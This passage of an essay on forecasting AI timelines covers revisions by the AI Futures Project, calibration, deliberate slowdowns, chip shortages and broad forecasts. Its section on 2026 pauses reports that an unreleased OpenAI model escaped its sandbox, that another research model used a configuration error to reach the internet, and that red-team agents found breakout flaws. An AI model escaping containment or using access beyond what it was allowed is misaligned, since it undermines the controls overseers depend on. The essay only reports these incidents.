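Assuming a constant pace is generous, because Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. When they accounted for this, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. More fundamentally, an accurate forecast of 2025 revenue is hardly evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development, which the scenario's 2027 events depend on.

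### The same team's medians

The team also revised its forecasts repeatedly. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians from publication to November 2026, grouped by milestone. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts and its three 2026 updates. "AGI" in the group's records means TED-AI. The TED-AI dates for April 2026 are calculated from the project's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

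| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | not stated | 2030 |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| TED-AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
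| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | likely in 2027 | 2027 |

Both forecasters moved their dates later until January 2026, then earlier in April, slightly earlier in August, and much earlier in November. Lifland's January 2035 forecast is for TED-AI and his 2027 forecast is for an AI researcher, so the eight-year gap between them is not a revision. In November he moved his AI researcher forecast about three years earlier. The table has no November date for TED-AI because Lifland and colleagues summarized that forecast as a probability of arrival before 2028.

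Until August, the group hadn't settled whether its forecasts should allow for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members allowed for this while others didn't. From August, all the forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This change could explain part of that month's small shift in the dates.

### What the revisions show

In November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to around 2030, which still left a good deal of probability on earlier years. Twelve months later he had reversed the change. People often treat a changed forecast as an admission of error, and Marcus did so in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, where he took the move to 2030 as proof that AGI wasn't coming in 2027 and that American policy had rested on a fantasy.

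A good forecaster should revise her forecasts, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she says 40% today and expects to say 60% next month, she already has reason to say 60%.

This rule needs a small correction for median dates, because they move later whenever time passes without the event. The invented forecast from the first section has its median in the autumn of 2030. If 2026 ends without the event and nothing else changes, the 5% for that year disappears, the remaining probabilities scale up, and the median moves to February 2031 (assuming 4% a year after 2030), a shift of under five months in a year. This effect may explain some of the movement in the Metaculus medians that moved later. It explains little of the change in Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, which moved by about two and a half years in nine months.

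Lifland and Kokotajlo were both slow to absorb new evidence, much as the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys were. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted short timelines because people who work on AI safety lean towards them. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022 and never moved later in that time. Their revisions since 2025 have gone in both directions, which is a better sign.

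The size of the revisions is harder to judge, because a large revision can mean that the earlier intervals were too narrow or that the new evidence was unusually strong.

Strong evidence does not explain the 2025 changes in forecasts well. Lifland's shift in July came from corrections to the group's model and from a METR trial that found AI had slowed programmers down, and his shift in November came from early results of the replacement model. Of these, only the METR trial was a new measurement. Kokotajlo's shift in August followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose views he broadly agreed with. Greenblatt was moving in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that full automation of AI research within three years looked about half as likely as before. When forecasters persuade each other, their forecasts move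 together, and the agreement can look like independent confirmation.

The revisions of 2026 rest on more evidence, since METR had published new measurements before the April update. In January, Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder even odds of arriving by late 2029. His August forecast with Lifland and Halstead had a 90th percentile of April 2030, which leaves roughly a one in eight chance of arrival after late 2029. Moving from even odds to seven to one requires evidence that is seven times as probable if the Automated Coder arrives by late 2029 as if it arrives later. METR's faster trend might account for some of that shift, and Kokotajlo's impression of one model and the change in what he was forecasting account for some of the rest.

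Lifland and Kokotajlo had the same evidence and much the same model, but in August Lifland's 80% interval spanned 43 years, from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's spanned just over three, from January 2027 to April 2030. It's hard to see how both could be the right width. Lifland's interval contains every median he has given for this milestone, but Kokotajlo's barely contains the median he gave in January.

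Lifland's revision in November was large even for him. His August numbers imply roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and he must have given a Superhuman AI Researcher a lower chance because it is harder to achieve. In November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher by then was more likely than not. His odds rose from at most 1:4 to better than even, so the new evidence had to be at least four times as probable if such a researcher arrives by then as if it doesn't.

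METR's report could be that strong if its central estimate is right, because the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. It is much weaker if the true acceleration is near 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising. And if Mowshowitz is right that forecasters were slow to believe the companies' own reports, part of the group's jump was an update it should have made earlier in the year. So both explanations are partly right for November, since the evidence was strong and the August forecasts had given it too low a probability.

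Critics who expected later dates have also had a mixed year. FutureSearch had forecast a superhuman coder in 2033. When several forecasters pushed back their dates in 2025, Schwarz called this light evidence that his company had disagreed in the right direction, but he added that the others would still have been closer if the takeoff came in 2029 or 2032. By the same standard, November's revisions are light evidence against FutureSearch, because they are also only changes of opinion.

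### Who has been too optimistic, and about what

*AI 2027* is a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's near future that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could take the earlier story for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That assessment isn't independent, because Alexander wrote it when he was about to publish the sequel with Kokotajlo.

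Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. An outside assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also lists what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to shift the standard later.

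*2025 in AI predictions* reviewed a wider set of forecasts and found that predictions about 2025, made in 2023 or later, had mostly overestimated AI. It warned of a selection effect, because the people who make notable predictions about next year are those who expect AI to be impressive soon. Sceptics rarely publish dated forecasts, so their mistakes are rarely counted.

AI Digest ran a survey that asked everyone the same questions about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts with the AI Futures Project in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The typical forecast for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 81%. But forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two.

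Cotra took part in that survey and scored her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. If both errors are common, AI in 2025 did worse on tests than forecasters expected and better in practice, at least as measured by revenue. The usual worry is the opposite, that AI does well on tests and disappoints in practice.

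The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, underestimated how well models would do on tests. Their median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, but a model reached 33%. The benchmark's problem sets change, so the forecast and the result may refer to slightly different problems. The institute still thinks recent results show the median expert substantially underestimating progress. Lifland said in 2022 that he and the forecasting crowd had also underestimated progress, when models did far better than expected on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

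People still argue over the older, longer forecasts. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Her median arrival date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, 2050 will look badly wrong, although a median of 2050 allows for an early arrival. If AI progress stalls, 2050 could still prove more accurate than 2040. For now, readers can judge her method only by its assumptions, because the outcome isn't known yet.

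### Carlini's ninety per cent intervals

Some overconfidence is visible before anyone knows the outcome. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, asked readers of his website to forecast AI in 2027 and 2030. He explained in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that many people he talked to were very confident about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier.

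He set 30 questions. Where the answer was a number, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it. One question asked what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a recognised programming contest. A reader who knew nothing about the subject could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain to be right.

*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that readers answered a question about 2027 by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them, so at least half the readers will be wrong whatever happens.

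One question like this wouldn't prove much, since the same event can surprise a whole group of careful forecasters. But careful forecasters would make up for it by doing very well on other questions, and Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. He saw it both in people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who think language models will never be useful.

His respondents were readers of a technical blog, and most probably had little practice at giving intervals. Lifland's 43-year range shows that a practised forecaster can avoid the mistake. But the exercise is a reason to distrust a narrow interval from anyone without a record of giving intervals that contained the right answer.

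### How much so short a record can establish

It takes many forecasts to show that a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose eight of a forecaster's first ten 80% intervals contain the answer. The chance of that result is 30% for a calibrated forecaster and 12% for one whose intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time. Eight out of ten therefore favours the calibrated forecaster by just two and a half to one, and only if the ten questions are unrelated. The predictions in *AI 2027* are closely related, since nearly half of them concern computing power and most of the others depend on it.

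The grades suggest that the scenario predicted the direction of AI progress in 2025 and early 2026 well, but that its pace was somewhat too fast. This record is more useful than that of people who made no checkable predictions, but it can't show whether events to which this group assigns a 50% chance happen about half the time. When a reader asked about the coming year's data, the AI Futures Project replied that it should narrow the group's uncertainty on average. The uncertainty could also grow, the reply added, particularly if AI appears to be further off, because the remaining probability would then be spread over more years.

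The outcome at the end of 2027 will help us judge between forecasters less than people may expect. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and a sceptic gives it 3%. Its arrival by then would favour the first forecaster by about 17 to 1, but its absence would favour the sceptic by only about 2 to 1, because the first forecaster also gave that outcome a 50% chance.

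## What could delay events: deliberate slowdowns, supply limits and slow adoption

The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. An estimate of what will probably happen also has to account for the chance that someone does.

### Removing the condition

This takes three numbers. The ones below are invented.

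| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of the milestone in 2027 in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70% | 55% | 38.5% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Overall | 100% | | 41.5% |

With these values, each percentage point of slowdown risk lowers the total by 0.45 points, so an 11% chance of a slowdown brings the 55% down to even odds. Lifland and colleagues wrote only that an SAR would "likely" arrive in 2027, so we can't tell whether their forecast would stay above 50% without the condition.

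The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, although alarming progress would probably be the cause of one. Suppose there is a 55% chance that AI would reach the milestone in 2027 at full speed, and that a slowdown has a 40% chance if AI is on course to do so and an 18% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a slowdown is still about 30%, but if one slowdown in ten fails to prevent the milestone, the chance of reaching it falls to about 35%.

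Both results depend on what counts as a slowdown. The 10% in the table suits a drastic slowdown, such as an industry-wide pause lasting most of the year. No company did anything like that in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. On 18 August, Heath reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the details in the first row below. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again.

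Anthropic's delay concerns pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | two weeks | its largest planned run started on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | both resumed on 1 October |
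| Anthropic, November | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | start planned for January |

The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed these flaws and barred internet access before restarting. OpenAI's statement came on 23 October, three weeks after the restart.

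Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are joining them. The company says it will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

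### How much time such measures buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay from Anthropic's pretraining pause and from two versions of a "waiting period", during which a company can't use a new model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and its head, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

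The last column below isn't Lifland's. It starts from the invented 55%, spreads it evenly over the months of 2027 and subtracts the delay.

| Measure | Median delay to an SAR | Median delay to TED-AI | Chance of an SAR in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days | 55% |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 53% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 46% |

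Lifland gives the figure in the first row for dangerous capabilities in general and thinks it is slightly too low. A six-week pause in pretraining can delay capabilities by only a few days because the company keeps finding better methods while it waits and uses them in the later run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei nevertheless calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause can use up much of a company's lead without changing the date of an SAR by much, especially if its rivals carry on.

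A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to each new model. It also matters more as research speeds up, since a two-month wait is a third of a six-month development cycle but all of a two-month one. This would explain why TED-AI, which comes later, is delayed more than an SAR. Research continues during a wait because researchers can still use the previous model, but the lost time adds up from one model to the next.

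The bottom row is generous, as Lifland says, because it assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, if the 30% chance of a slowdown referred to this rule, the overall probability in the first table would be about 52% instead of 41.5%. How much to adjust a forecast therefore depends on the kind of slowdown expected.

### The prospects for a larger slowdown

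Support for slowing down grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible later. They said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together didn't exist.

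Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, as opponents.

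The agreement is narrower than it seems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The companies also haven't agreed on what to limit. Mowshowitz reported in late November that OpenAI had suggested tracking how well models predict text during pretraining. A few days later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. OpenAI and Google had released new frontier models in the meantime, but these reflect work from earlier months and can't show whether research has slowed since.

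Amodei thinks only a law would bind every company, but the US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encourages steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help them handle an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

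One of the main arguments against slowing down is that the United States could lose to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that American companies have proven, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States would lose less of its lead than people usually assume. If the estimate is right, Congress has more room to slow AI development without a treaty.

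The same estimate suggests a limit on how long the United States alone could delay the milestone. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese ones didn't, a Chinese company might reach it about seven months later than an American one would have, or later still if it had no American work to follow. That could move an SAR from the second half of 2027 into 2028, but probably not into the 2030s.

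So far there is good evidence that companies will pause for a few weeks, especially after an accident, but little evidence that anyone will impose a pause of many months in time to affect 2027. Another serious accident could change that quickly. A 30% chance of a drastic slowdown seems high, though not unreasonable.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Companies may also slow down because they can't get enough computing power. AI chips need memory to hold the model and electricity to run, so a shortage of either limits computing power much as a shortage of chips would. Factories and power plants take years to build, so new projects can do little to relieve a shortage in 2027.

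A rough calculation shows how much such a shortage might slow progress. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.7 doublings, and software efficiency about threefold, or 1.6 doublings. If training compute grows as fast as the stock of chips, effective compute doubles about 3.3 times a year. The table shows how long a year's worth of progress would take if growth in chips fell. Its second row uses the earlier estimate that Anthropic's software progress may now be three times as fast as before.

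| | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year | Chips grow twofold a year | Chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves at its old rate | 12 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| Software improves three times as fast | 12 months | 13.5 months | 16 months |

The faster software improves, the less a shortage of new chips delays the milestone. But delays estimated this way are probably too short, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage would slow software progress too. If experiments are the main limit on research, as Erdil believes, the delay could be far longer. A single company could still avoid part of a shortage, at least for a while, by outbidding others for chips.

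A shortage affects later forecast dates more than earlier ones. Slower growth in chips might delay an SAR from September 2027 to early 2028, but a forecast for 2035 depends on eight more years of growth that someone has to pay for. The AI Futures Project expects growth in training compute to slow.

METR saw no shortage that would hold Anthropic back within twelve months, but it had low confidence in that finding. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. The finding also covers only one company, which was spending heavily. It is some evidence that a shortage won't stop Anthropic in 2027, but it doesn't rule out a sudden disruption such as a war that closes chip factories.

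### A breakthrough that the economy doesn't notice

Even if an SAR arrives on time, most people may see little change that year. An SAR would first work inside an AI company. For the wider economy to change, other businesses would have to buy the AI its research produced, learn to trust it and reorganise their work around it.

A small economic effect from AI today is weak evidence of a small effect in two years, because adoption can grow fast from a tiny base. Mowshowitz reports that purchases made by AI agents rose 80-fold in three months, but were so rare to begin with that they don't yet affect the overall economy. Suppose agents now make 0.01% of all purchases. Another 80-fold rise would bring them to 0.8%, which few people would notice, and one more would bring them to 64%. Growth would surely slow before then.

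The amount people produce can also grow much faster than its value. Mowshowitz cites a user, Eli Tyre, who had Anthropic's Fable model estimate what his last two months of software would once have taken to build. It estimated at least 7,000 hours and $500,000, while Tyre had spent 70 hours of screen time. Even if the estimate is right, he might never have paid $500,000 for that software. When something becomes a hundred times cheaper to make, people start making versions that weren't worth the money before, so economic output rises by much less than a hundredfold.

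Employment forecasts therefore need a second estimate, for the time between capability and use. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, and even odds that it would then take less than ten years to do half of them. If the two estimates are independent, there is only a 12.5% chance that such AI arrives by 2027 and then does half of knowledge jobs within ten years, and most of the losses could come late in that period. Someone who accepts both estimates therefore need not bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028, although a reader on Astral Codex Ten argued that they should. The reader also wanted to count newly created jobs, which matters because AI could take over half of today's jobs while total employment held steady.

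People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that it wouldn't have to wait for any of this, because an AI company can use an SAR to build better AI without outside customers. *Quickly, There's No Time* predicts that this would quickly lead to TED-AI or superintelligence. Anthropic's staff recently reported their largest productivity gains from a model that the public couldn't use, which supports the claim about customers.

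Slow adoption matters more over longer periods, because AI companies need money from customers and investors to keep buying chips. If businesses were slow to adopt AI and investors lost patience, research would slow. But a company that already has its chips could probably continue its research for a year or more, which is long enough for the intelligence explosion that these forecasters describe. If they are right, the economy could look fairly ordinary until shortly before it changed completely, so normal employment figures in late 2027 would be weak evidence that no intelligence explosion had begun.

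## How wide an honest forecast should be, and how to act on it

Nobody can put a firm probability on a slowdown or a chip shortage, and forecasters disagree about the date even if neither happens. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks this rules out any confident forecast, early or late. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, he argues for spreading the probability over many years.

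### Ord's argument

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He starts from the fact that well-informed people, drawing on evidence from different fields, have disagreed about the date for years. Anyone who confines a forecast to a few years must think that nearly all the experts outside that range are wrong. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each is right about half the time.

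Ord adds that many experts' own forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet his 80% interval for TED-AI at the time ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord also compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks combining them would be a reasonable approach.

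Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that the median was still 2038 in July and gives more of his reasons. Nobody knows how many more abilities AI will need after it masters today's benchmarks. Growth in computing power may also slow, because some of it came from switching existing chip production to AI, which can't go on indefinitely.

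Kokotajlo's forecast also shows why Ord objects to planning for one date. It implied a 28% chance of TED-AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong. It would be unprepared if TED-AI arrived earlier and would miss the chance to use the extra time if it arrived later.

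Ord expects politicians to make two other mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, which probably won't happen until events are under way and only crude responses are possible.

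He recommends hedging instead, by preparing more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He also wants some people to work on projects that take five years or more. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies may be different and China's chip industry may be much stronger, so he advises against tying every plan to today's politics.

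The argument from disagreement depends on the experts being equally well informed. Someone who thinks that METR's staff know far more than most academics about the current pace of research can reasonably give their views more weight. A broad forecast can also put a lot of probability on the next few years. Kokotajlo's gave 28% before late January 2029, while Ord's gave about 10% by March of that year. So someone can agree with Ord about how broad a forecast should be and still think transformative AI fairly likely in 2027.

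### How wide the published intervals are

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts for superintelligence were even wider than Ord's. The figures are in the last two rows below and come from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*.

| Forecast | Milestone | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
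| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | October 2070 | 43 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord read it in March 2026 | TED-AI | 2027 | after 2050 | over 23 years |
| Ord, March 2026 | transformative AI | about 2029 | about 2126 | 97 years |
| Lifland, January 2026 | superintelligence | 2028 | 2165 | 137 years |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | superintelligence | 2027 | 2195 | 168 years |

Lifland's figure is consistent with his other forecasts. In December 2025 his interval for the Automated Coder ended in 2085, and superintelligence should take longer. Kokotajlo has both the narrowest and the widest interval in the table, partly because the two intervals are for different milestones. In some of the group's simulations, AI automates coding but the intelligence explosion stalls, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. The August forecasts also assume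 that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

The exact upper end of such a wide interval means little. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence an 85% chance of arriving by 2060 and adds 0.1 percentage points for each year after that. The 90th percentile is then 2110. If the chance by 2060 is 89% instead, the 90th percentile is 2070, so a difference of four percentage points moves the end of the interval by 40 years.

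Kokotajlo's statements about the late end of his forecast are hard to reconcile. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he gave about a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. That puts his 90th percentile before 2050, but Ord read Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast as reaching 90% only after 2050. Kokotajlo may have meant something easier than TED-AI by "AGI", or he may have changed his mind. For planning, the chance of arrival by a particular date, such as the end of 2027 or 2040, is more useful than the 90th percentile.

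Readers of Ord's essay asked how to explain these forecasts to friends who don't think in distributions. One suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th. Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. His summary is much better than a single year, but it leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median was 2050 even assuming AGI arrives this century.

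### Uncertainty within a model and between models

Running a simulation thousands of times shows how much the date depends on the model's inputs. But every run uses the same equations, so the resulting interval doesn't allow for the chance that the equations are wrong.

The AI Futures Project's replacement of its 2025 model shows how large that second kind of error can be. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating time horizon, the forecast date for a superhuman coder became five years later, moving from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of this delay to new parameter values and another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff. The other three years came mostly from changes to how the model works. The new model gives AI a smaller effect on research before it can do all the coding, which added about two years,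 and includes the computing power that experiments need, which added one.

The old model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by a certain date, and the new model lowered that chance to 9%. Lifland widens his forecasts by hand to allow for such errors. In December 2025, he moved his simulation's 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

Models from different schools of thought differ even more. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint paper by proponents of two widely read accounts of the future. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly through superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Changing a doubling time would not reconcile these views.

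A forecaster who takes several models seriously can combine them in a mixture. This means multiplying each model's probability by the forecaster's confidence in that model, then adding the results. Suppose that a fast model, in which AI research speeds itself up, gives transformative AI a 60% chance before 2028. A trend model, in which progress continues at a steady pace, gives 10%, and a bottleneck model, in which shortages and missing abilities hold AI back, gives 5%. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the mixture is

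0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 28.5%

All these numbers are invented. The table shows what happens when only the weights change.

| Fast model | Trend model | Bottleneck model | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 28.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 29.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.5% |

The forecast for 2027 depends mostly on the weight given to the fast model. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the bottleneck model to the trend model changes the forecast by one percentage point, but taking 0.1 from each and giving it to the fast model adds more than ten. Two people who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive in 2035 or 2060 may therefore give nearly the same probability for 2027.

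The three methods in the AI Futures Project's August forecast all fed into the same model of AI research, so the forecast wasn't a mixture in this sense.

### What the evidence since March changes

The strongest reply to Ord is that he wrote eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. Uncertainty should shrink as evidence comes in, and Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027.

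For example, suppose a doubling in the pace of research had a 70% chance of showing up by now if the mixture's fast model is right, 20% if the trend model is right and 10% if the bottleneck model is right. Seeing that doubling would raise the fast model's weight from 0.4 to 0.76 and the chance of transformative AI before 2028 from 28.5% to about 47%. If the measurement showed no doubling, the chance would fall to about 17%. A forecaster who keeps the weights at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after November is ignoring evidence, unless those weights already allowed for it.

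Someone who started with Ord's forecast would need stronger evidence. If that forecast gave a 5% chance of transformative AI before 2028, raising it to 35%, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, would require evidence about ten times as probable if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Evidence with a ratio of four, the minimum that Lifland's November revision required, would raise the 5% to only 17%.

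A ratio of ten seems too high for a heavily redacted report on one company. METR's report also doesn't answer one of Ord's main objections. In Wiblin's interview, Ord argued that research involves spotting important problems and inventing new approaches, which AI hadn't yet shown it could do. METR found that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions on its own. Ord also thought progress might flatten out as problems get harder. METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is some evidence against that, though only for the near future.

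A broad forecast would stay broad even after very strong evidence about 2027. METR's report gives almost no evidence about whether transformative AI would arrive in 2040 or 2090 if it doesn't arrive soon. If the probability of arrival before 2028 rose from 5% to 35% and the rest of the distribution kept its shape, the new 90th percentile would be the old 85th, which is probably still decades away. The evidence supports moving a good deal of probability to the next two years, but not a narrow interval around 2027. More evidence may follow, since Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers.

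### What a chance near 30% warrants

A government that announced an event with a 30% chance as a fact would probably be wrong, but it could still have good reason to prepare for it. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the event.

This rule makes the dispute over weights less important than it looks. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whether the probability is 18%, 28.5% or 39%, while one that costs half the loss isn't worth taking at any of them. The decision depends on how much one trusts the fast model only when the precaution costs between 18% and 39% of the loss. Writing an emergency plan or requiring companies to report incidents probably costs little enough to justify at any of these probabilities.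 Spending all one's savings by the end of 2027 is not justified, because one will most likely still need them in 2028.

### Plans for an early date, a late date or both

Some preparation is useful only if transformative AI comes early, such as an emergency plan built around the models and officials of 2027, and some only if it comes late, such as a five-year course to train AI inspectors. Better security at AI companies helps in both cases, because a thief could steal a dangerous model whenever it is built. The table uses an invented value for each kind of preparation and shows the average at three of the probabilities above.

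| Preparation | Value if AI arrives before 2028 | Value if later | Average at 18% | Average at 28.5% | Average at 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only if early | 10 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Useful only if late | 0 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Equally useful in both cases | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Aimed at an early date, somewhat useful later | 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

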